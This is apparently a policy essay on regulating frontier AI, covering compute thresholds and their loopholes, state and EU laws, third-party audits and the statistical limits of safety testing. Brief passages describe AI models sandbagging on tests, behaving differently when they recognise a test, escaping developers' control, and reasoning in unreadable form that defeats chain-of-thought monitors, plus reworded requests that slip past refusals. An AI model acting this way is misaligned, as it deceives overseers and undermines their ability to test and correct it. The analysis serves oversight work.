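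Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. According to the newspaper, the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

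The permanent ban is a ceiling, since it forbids a level of capability however the developer reaches it. But it covers development as well as deployment, so a developer would have to predict before training whether the finished model would be illegal. That prediction depends on how the banned AI is defined, and the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary, includes AI that can match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The summary's wording arguably covers models that companies already sell.

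Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity. No regulator can test for that directly. The new department could fulfil its duty to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence only if people were still able to destroy it. The temporary pause is easier to enforce because nobody has to recognise superintelligence, although the government would still have to define advanced AI.

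Limits on training could also reduce the United States' lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It also estimates that restrictions on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. A government concerned mainly with China would therefore have reason to prefer a pass mark for release to a limit on training.

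### Computing power as the working rule

The rule on inputs that governments already use is a threshold of computing power, counted in operations such as additions and multiplications. A common way to estimate the operations in pretraining is to multiply the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, by the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data, and then by 6. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

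6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Models don't become dangerous at either number. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, so the European threshold covered the best models of the time, while the American one was meant for their successors.

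*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, partly because outsiders can verify it. The paper recommends using these thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. A badly chosen threshold would then mostly create paperwork for some harmless models, though the greater danger is that it would miss a harmful one.

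That danger has grown because of progress after pretraining. Developers now get large improvements from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and from letting the model reason for longer when it answers. The extra reasoning doesn't add to the computing power counted as training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. A threshold set between the two would have exempted GPT-5 while covering GPT-4.5.

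*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that the law should apply to companies rather than individual models, with a trigger such as spending on AI research and development. Such a trigger would cover all of a large developer's models, however it divided its computing power among them. But it could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The EU keeps some flexibility by letting the European Commission use other grounds, including benchmark results, to designate models trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk.

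### How developers can game a rule on inputs

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier warned in a 2025 paper, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, that unclear rules for counting cost and computing power leave loopholes. Suppose a law applies at 10²⁶ operations and counts only each model's final training run. A company trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, uses another 4 × 10²⁵ to have it write millions of practice problems with solutions, and trains a second model on them with 3 × 10²⁵. The law covers neither model, although the company used 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in total.

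The second model's official total is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, although 1.6 × 10²⁶ contributed to it, so neither model crosses the trigger. The law could count all the operations that contributed to the second model, but legislators would then have to decide how far back to count and how to treat practice problems the company bought from someone else.

Counting too much can also discourage safety work, which Casper and colleagues want accounting rules to avoid. If safety training counts towards the total, a company just below the trigger can stay there by doing less of it.

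A waiting period also has loopholes, because a company could use the new model for research on unmonitored computers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research therefore needs audited accounts of how a company uses its chips.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work. A company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publishes the totals once an independent auditor has checked them. Companies would then limit the share of their computing power used for capabilities research, which is 64% in an example of these totals. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI self-improvement, by a year, far more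 than the estimated effect of a 60-day wait.

Sorting computing jobs by purpose is harder than logging them. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that there are many edge cases. For example, a company might collect training data while serving customers, so Larsen and Dean list customer traffic separately if the company later trains on it. Chips and days are easier to measure than danger, but a regulator that relies on them also has to decide what each job was for and find any chips the company didn't declare.

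### Whether AI varies too much for fixed rules

Coglianese and Crum think prescriptive regulation of general-purpose AI is generally infeasible. Prescriptive rules impose fixed requirements on a product's design or on the conduct of the companies that make or use it. For AI, such a rule would specify exactly how to design and train algorithms. Prescriptive rules can work where one solution suits everybody, as it may for a single-purpose tool, but they argue that general-purpose AI varies too much for that in almost every respect.

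AI models have such varied uses that their developers are often surprised by what they can do, and a regulator can hardly prescribe a solution to every problem. Designs vary too. Engineers first built transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to process language, and later used them to analyse images and predict how proteins fold. Training is sensitive to small differences, including in how developers collect, format or compress the data, and models also pick up unintended biases from the data. Coglianese and Crum accept that some ways of building AI are better than others, but they don't think a regulator can specify them.

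This is a convincing argument against detailed rules about data or design. For instance, a requirement to delete every paper on making viruses spread more easily would work only if the regulator knew which texts teach a model this skill. A model might learn the same thing from several harmless-looking papers, or from text that another model wrote.

The argument is much weaker against waiting periods. A waiting period is a fixed requirement on a company's conduct, so it falls within Coglianese and Crum's definition. But regulators can set one with hardly any of the knowledge that Coglianese and Crum say they lack. The same wait can apply to a transformer and to whatever replaces it, and nobody has to predict which use will go wrong. A cap on computing power for research has the same advantage.

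Coglianese and Crum observe that a model retrained on newer data is effectively a new model, which is a problem for a waiting period. If every retrained model had to wait 60 days, a company that updated its model weekly would always be using one that was two months out of date. The design with checkpoints avoids this by applying only to substantial gains in capability, but the regulator then has to measure those gains. Coglianese and Crum are pessimistic about measurement too. They think performance standards may often be as infeasible as prescriptive rules, so a supporter of outcome thresholds who uses their argument against method rules also has to answer their doubts about performance standards.

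A narrow prohibition works only while its assumptions hold. A ban on training against a chain-of-thought monitor, for example, assumes that models reason in readable text. Developers might switch to what researchers call neuralese, in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read, and the ban would then have no effect. To keep models' reasoning readable, the regulator would have to forbid neuralese, which would mean prescribing a design. That might prevent a harmless and more efficient way of building models, and the regulator would have to revise the rule whenever developers found another unreadable way for models to reason.

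## The case for regulating developers' risk management instead

Management-based regulation suits cases where a regulator knows neither the right method nor a reliable way to measure the result. In the virus example, the developer would choose its own test and limit, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded the limit.

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), compare regulating risk management to walking a dog on a leash. Unlike a guardrail, a leash works only while somebody holds it, so companies would have to keep checking their systems and revising their plans. One of their examples is a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to identify her, and the human driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside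 reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. The reviewer would have needed enough experience to notice the gap, but not a numerical standard for recognising pedestrians, though such gaps are easier to see in hindsight.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to hold to a standard

Coglianese and Crum accept performance standards for AI that does one well-defined job. A regulator can require an AI-assisted brake to pass the same test as any other brake. A standard can also work for a general-purpose model that a company uses for a single task, such as checking citations in legal documents. In each case the regulator can name the problem in advance and has some way to test for it.

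Suppose a restaurant uses a general-purpose model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. A test of how often it gets orders right would cover most of what could go wrong. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and the old test would not detect that danger. People keep finding new uses for these models, and developers usually learn of them before regulators do. Coglianese and Crum therefore want developers to set their own performance standards, while regulators make sure they take the job seriously.

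This is a strong argument against writing standards for everything a model might do. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, because there are few of them. California, New York and Illinois all define catastrophic risk by the same kinds of conduct: a model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Legislators have named these problems in advance, but they still need a good enough test to set a performance standard.

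Coglianese and Crum would allow specific rules alongside management duties where a problem is well understood, such as a rule that a chatbot must mention a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. A legislature could likewise add a threshold for help with viruses to a management-based law if it had a test it trusted.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A law on frontier AI also has to settle whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan want it to apply to companies. They warn that if it applied only to models with a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive people, a developer could stay outside the law by never testing for that property. The public would then lose information that it can hardly get from anyone else. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which a company can't avoid by skipping tests.

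They also point out that some risks don't come from any single model. One is the theft of algorithms, which Westover also fears. Another arises when a developer has a very capable model with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. A regulator who tests one model at a time would miss this risk, because each might pass a virus test on its own even though someone using both could get serious help.

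Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. American law regulates drugs product by product, because what a company does after making a pill rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky by managing itself badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A widely used AI model is more like the bank's product, because its developer keeps changing it and has to protect it against new kinds of attack.

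The comparison is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether to use thresholds, because bank regulators also set numerical minimums for capital. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the covered companies would have to do, so a legislature could adopt their trigger and still require every model to reach a pass mark.

### Who sets the threshold in current law

Most existing law on frontier AI is management-based. The American version follows a principle of "trust but verify", which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that because companies have much of the technical expertise, the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better laws.

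California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. It requires large developers to publish a framework that defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk (AGORA legislation database, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and meets the law's trigger of 10²⁶ operations. The developer sets the capability thresholds itself and decides in its framework what happens when a model crosses one. It must review its safeguards when deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively inside the company, but the law doesn't forbid it from going ahead if those safeguards are weak.

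The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further, barring large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) replaced this with duties close to California's. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle risks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days. The final law takes effect in January 2027 and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. That office may be able to demand more precise frameworks. The final law also drops the outside audits that earlier drafts required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

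Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first in the country to require such audits.

The European Union gives developers more instructions. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers still choose their own thresholds, which the code calls risk tiers, but the tiers must be measurable and based on capability, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. A developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise it must strengthen its safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it. Developers also report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

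| Law or code | Who sets the capability threshold | What follows when a model crosses it | Regular outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developer | Whatever the developer's framework prescribes | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Developer | Whatever the developer's framework prescribes | No audit; a state office oversees developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
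| Illinois | Developer | Whatever the developer's framework prescribes | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU code | Developer, under rules on how to define it | Developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable | AI Office, and in many cases external evaluators | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

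The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The provisions on frameworks and thresholds in the American laws in the table don't give states this power.

### Limits that developers choose for themselves

If developers set their own limits and are punished for breaking them, they have a reason to set easy limits and word them vaguely. Suppose one company promises that experts will attack its safeguards for 100 hours before every release, but once stops after 90. It has broken its framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million. A second company promises "appropriate testing" and does 5 hours. California would struggle to prove a violation, even though this company tested its model far less.

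A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. Under all three state laws, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission. A developer whose new model unexpectedly crosses a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change publicly a few weeks later. An attentive reader might notice the change sooner, because the developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time of release.

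The fines are unlikely to prevent this. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company its law covers, and a negligible share for the largest. The EU's maximum is much more serious, at $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

The main defence of the American approach is that publication lets people compare companies. A developer whose limit is much weaker than its rivals' has to defend it to journalists, customers and legislators. A government that doesn't know where to set a threshold can also learn from where several companies set theirs. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. This choice matters because people can't compare companies whose frameworks promise only that testing will be appropriate.

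However, publication doesn't show whether a company kept its promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California has no systematic way to check, and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, but these measures help only if an employee knows about a problem and is willing to report it.

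### Private regulators with a public licence

If a government lacks the staff to check developers itself, it can license others to do it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an ambitious version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
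2. It licenses private companies to act as regulators if they can show that their methods are likely to achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI developer has to hire a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The private regulator decides what the developer must do and checks that it does it.
5. The government monitors the results, and takes away the licence of a private regulator whose clients fall short.

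Private regulators would compete for clients, which gives them a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive ways to keep AI safe. They could also compete by being lenient, which the last step is supposed to prevent. The scheme therefore still uses an outcome threshold, but the government applies it to the private regulator's record instead of to each model.

This could work well for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe under a lax regulator and a 0.1% chance under a careful one. If each regulator oversees four models for five years, the lax one has an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophes and the careful one a 98% chance. The government could hardly tell them apart by their records, and developers would have a strong incentive to hire whichever was easier to please. To distinguish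 them more reliably, the government would have to count near misses or inspect the private regulators' work directly.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, includes the same licences and competition. According to a supporter's statement in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office, the act's coverage depends on spending on AI research and development, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that in the July version an under secretary would license independent verification organisations to assess the very largest developers. Companies that violate the act's transparency and reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per day.

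The verifiers would have a more demanding job than the auditors in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to determine whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which mainly means publishing a framework and following it. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. According to King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, verifiers under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would judge whether the framework itself would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it. A strict verifier could then reject a limit that was too lenient.

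The bill does not define "adequate" with a number, so it is hard to predict how strict verifiers would be. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without writing a single testing method into law. But one competent verifier might accept a 1% chance of catastrophe while another might reject it, and developers would get to choose between them. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets a measurable outcome so that private regulators can't compete over what counts as safe.

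According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, the July version would still let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one that it uses only internally. That version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would not override stronger state laws, and that it sets no binding federal safety standards. Even the most developed federal proposal for verification would thus leave someone other than the government to set the limits.

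### What auditors would examine

A test score is only a small part of what an auditor needs. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, recommends giving auditors secure access to companies' unpublished information and having them assess the whole organisation. They would look at how a company uses its models internally, how well it protects them from theft and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor might find that a company's tests were sound but that managers had approved a release before the results arrived.

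Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, in which the auditor has to take a good deal on trust. At the highest, auditors monitor the company continuously and can detect even deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier developers generally and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced, which suggests that auditing is still far from the highest level.

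Audits of this kind are the best answer to the objection that companies will write plans for show. The danger is real. In 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case, a document meant to show that the aircraft was acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the company had left 40% of the hazards in the safety case open and another 30% unclassified. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, had signed off on the work.

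The Nimrod's adviser was supposed to be a thorough auditor, and a thorough audit would have found the open hazards. So the quality of a management-based system depends heavily on whether its auditors want to find problems.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to find few problems. Illinois addresses part of this by barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and by barring developers from making the fee depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and it can choose a different one next year.

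For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers worked with the state regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. In a randomly chosen half, plants were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing their own. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements.

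Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

Illinois could copy most of this. The state already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so it could collect the auditors' pay the same way and assign the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney, but a second opinion on a company's safety decisions takes weeks of work by people with rare skills, who may reasonably disagree with the first auditor.

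### The record in other industries

Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that management-based rules have reduced harm elsewhere. The larger study, Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), examines laws in fourteen American states that required factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Some of the laws were mild. Massachusetts, for example, required factories to write a plan but not to carry it out. Bennear followed about 31,000 factories across the country and compared changes at those that had to plan with changes at those that did not.

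Releases fell by roughly 30% more at the plants with a duty to plan. This is a large effect for a rule that required no particular method or result, and it supports the idea that companies overlook cheap improvements until they are made to look for them. But the effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the plants had used up the easy improvements or because planning had become routine. The plants also reported their own data, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

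The other study that Coglianese and Crum cite, by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017), found that fewer people fell ill from juice after the US Food and Drug Administration required juice makers to identify and control the points in production where contamination could occur. But the rule also set an outcome threshold by requiring a treatment that reduces the most dangerous microbes 100,000-fold, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the planning and how much from the threshold.

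Both results are encouraging for frontier AI, but they involved frequent harms that were recorded. Factories reported their releases every year, and health officials recorded outbreaks of illness, so researchers could see whether the plans worked and when they stopped working. Regulators have no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened, so if they rely on developers' plans, they have to judge them by something else, most obviously how the models perform in tests.

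## Whether dangerous outcomes can be measured before they happen

Test scores can substitute for missing accident records only if they predict well how much harm a model would do. An auditor reviewing a developer's plan needs those predictions to be roughly right, because the plan will cite test results. Accuracy matters much more under a law with outcome thresholds, because what the developer may do depends directly on the score.

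### From a cyberattack to a score

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal gang of ordinary skill cut off a region's electricity. Testers can't stage the attack, so they take a series of steps that end in a score, and each step rests on an assumption. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the main assumptions.

Testers begin by listing the ways a model could help a gang attack an electricity company, such as finding flaws in the company's software and writing code to exploit them. They assume the list is complete. If the gang instead has the model phone the company's help desk and talk an employee into resetting a password, tests of software skills will miss the danger.

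The testers then write tasks that stand in for the attack, perhaps 40 exercises on a simulated network. They assume that a model that fails the exercises would also fail at the real attack. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this holds only if success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. A model that can't find new software flaws would do badly in the exercises, but it might still get the gang into the network by trying millions of stolen passwords.

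During elicitation, the testers assume they get at least as much out of the model as the gang would. They can have an advantage because a regulator can make the developer hand over a version without safety training and let the testers train it further, while the gang has only the public version, which the developer monitors. The advantage disappears if someone steals the model, and it shrinks as people build better tools around it.

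Suppose the model completes 12 of the 40 exercises and the law's trigger is 15. With so few exercises, a model that would average 15 over many tests has about a one-in-five chance of completing 12 or fewer in any one test. More exercises would reduce this error, but they would not correct for a threat the test omits or a proxy that measures danger poorly.

To get from the score to an amount of harm, someone also has to estimate how many gangs would try, how many would use this model, how well electricity companies defend themselves and what a day without power costs. No one can get these estimates by testing the model.

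Barnett and Thiergart think the assumptions about threats, proxies and elicitation may be justifiable for misuse, because testers only have to anticipate what human criminals could think of, though that is still demanding if the criminals work for a government. They see no way at present to justify them for a model that acts on its own, since it might find a route no human has considered or underperform on tests on purpose. Outcome thresholds are therefore easier to defend for hacking and virus-making than for loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that evaluators have not agreed on methods even for hacking and weapons.

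Approving the next training run requires still more assumptions. The regulator has to test today's model for precursors, the simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the dangerous skill can't appear without the precursor, and if it takes enough additional computing power that testers can notice the precursor first. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody can rigorously justify either assumption. A record of accurate forecasts would help, but none exists, and there may not be many model generations left in which to build one.

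Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions and their reasons for believing them, and that outside experts review both. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or if the reasons were inadequate. Taken literally, the proposal would stop most frontier development now, because Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can justify the assumptions about autonomous models. A legislature that doesn't want this could still adopt the disclosure requirement, which would impose little burden and which the regulator could use to see which scores to distrust.

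### How many clean trials it takes

A safeguard threshold may require that a model almost never gives a dangerous answer. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

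If a model completes n trials without failing, a regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. At that confidence level, 300 clean trials are enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if the model fails once.

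Verifying aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours through trials would take 3 billion flight-hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Engineers instead calculate the rate from what they know about how parts fail. AI evaluators have no comparable knowledge, so they depend much more on trials.

For some dangers, the number of trials is manageable. A developer could put 3 million short questions to a chatbot if the answer mattered enough, but it couldn't run 3 million attempts to break into a realistic company network, each lasting days. Current tests are also far smaller. AIR-Bench, a collection of dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, contains 5,694 requests (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2025). A model that refused every one would have shown a failure rate below about 1 in 1,900, which would still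 allow for more than 500 dangerous answers if users sent it a million such requests.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and they aren't. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 AIR-Bench-style requests and wrote each in 20 ways, which gives 3,200 answers per model. If a model refused all 3,200, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.1%. But a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If all 20 versions always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 160 trials, and the bound would be 1.9%.

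The usual correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 20 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,200 answers count as about 305 independent ones, and the bound is 1%. The correction can't help when one team writes all the requests and overlooks the same trick every time, because the omission doesn't show up in the results.

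Test trials also differ from real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests multiplying a model's failure rate on a type of request by how often people make such requests. In tests, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed about twice as often on hateful requests. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Together, these figures imply a bad answer about self-harm in roughly 1 of every 90,000 messages and a hateful answer in roughly 1 of every 15,000.

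A failure rate measured on typical messages understates the risk from attackers, who can try many wordings and reuse any that work. Someone who tries 1,000 different wordings against a model that fails once in 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. For deliberate misuse, the hours a skilled person needs to break the safeguards are a better measure than the failure rate. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case even a very long clean record is weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

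### Working back from an acceptable risk

If a regulator can't measure risk directly, it can still use an acceptable level of risk to set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues propose that the regulator choose the acceptable level, model how capabilities lead to harm, and find the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds that level. Testers would then check only the capability. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use safety goals to decide what to require of power plants.

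In the electricity example, suppose the government allows AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major blackout. Analysts think 50 gangs a year will try to cause one, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without the model. They estimate that a model that can complete 15 of the 40 exercises would raise this chance to 3 in 100,000. Across 50 gangs, the increase adds up to 0.1 percentage points, which is the government's limit, so the threshold should be 15 exercises.

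Defining thresholds by expected harm lets regulators treat different dangers consistently. A regulator who sets separate thresholds for viruses and hacking may tolerate far more expected deaths from one than from the other without noticing. Using expected harm also requires regulators to consider how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm at all, which can make a threshold too strict if few people would ever misuse it.

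But if there are 500 gangs rather than 50, the same model adds a full percentage point and the threshold is much too lax. Errors like this multiply, so the product of five numbers, each of which could be off by a factor of 3, could be off by a factor of 243 if all the errors point the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, but the estimate could still easily be off by a factor of 12.

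This is the main reason Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about who might attack, so neither has all the information. A regulator can make it harder for a company to choose optimistic numbers by having separate experts estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one expert controls the total. A high estimate can lead to extra tests or a call to the regulator instead of an automatic ban.

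Regulators would also struggle to borrow an acceptable level of risk from other industries or countries. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The time limit matters too, because a threshold for harm within 12 months would not cover harm from a biological weapon that takes three years to build.

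A capability threshold set this way is at least as uncertain as the risk estimate behind it, though "15 exercises" sounds much more exact. Its advantage is that people argue about the estimate before any company has a finished model waiting for approval.

### Whether a test needs a theory behind it

Stanovsky and colleagues make the more basic objection that a regulator can't infer from a language model's safe answers in a test that it will give safe answers anywhere else. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, and engineers can promise this because they know what causes the damage. Nobody has a similar theory of why a language model answers as it does.

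Their experiment with the reworded requests supports this. They tested 11 openly available models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and had another AI model judge all 35,200 answers. The rewordings kept the meaning and changed things like capital letters and punctuation. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the wording, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by up to 20%. Some models refused to help with suicide or drug smuggling under one wording and gave instructions under another.

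These models were much smaller than frontier models, whose results may vary less. A tester who knows that wording matters can also try many wordings and count the worst result. But this only addresses a known source of variation, and Stanovsky and colleagues argue that nobody knows which other details matter.

People can predict outcomes well without knowing the mechanism behind them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this view of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It describes them as proxies whose value depends on calibration, meaning that success on the benchmark has to go with success outside it, which researchers can check.

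Test results can predict dangerous outcomes reliably only if researchers can check them against real cases. Researchers have many cases of AI giving wrong medical advice but none of AI causing a blackout. The relationship between test results and outcomes also has to hold from one model to the next. A trial of aspirin remains useful because human bodies stay much the same, but next year's model may be built and trained quite differently.

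Some theory would therefore help, but it needn't be a complete theory of neural networks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) observes that the tests with convincing evidence of validity all clearly define what they measure. Test designers in education and psychology now try to explain how the ability they measure causes the answers. For a cyberattack on an electricity network, much of the explanation can come from knowledge about such networks. If engineers know that an intruder must get past a particular control system to cut the power, a model that can't help the intruder do that probably can't help cause the blackout. Getting past the control system is the necessary step that Barnett and Thiergart ask for, and people understand control systems much better than language models.

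The objection is also stronger when a test is used to pass a model than when it is used to stop one. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of the network, the test has shown that it can do so, regardless of theory, but a failure shows only that these testers didn't get it to succeed. A high score on a dangerous capability is therefore good grounds for imposing duties, while a low score is weaker grounds for lifting them.

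Stanovsky and colleagues would stop using benchmarks as a basis for approval. For high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, they want human experts to supervise the system and auditors to check what it does in practice. For low-risk uses, they want warnings to users. This is sensible for a hospital or a court, but it doesn't help when a criminal gang uses the model, because the criminals are the ones supervising it.

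### The state of measurement in late 2026

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour.

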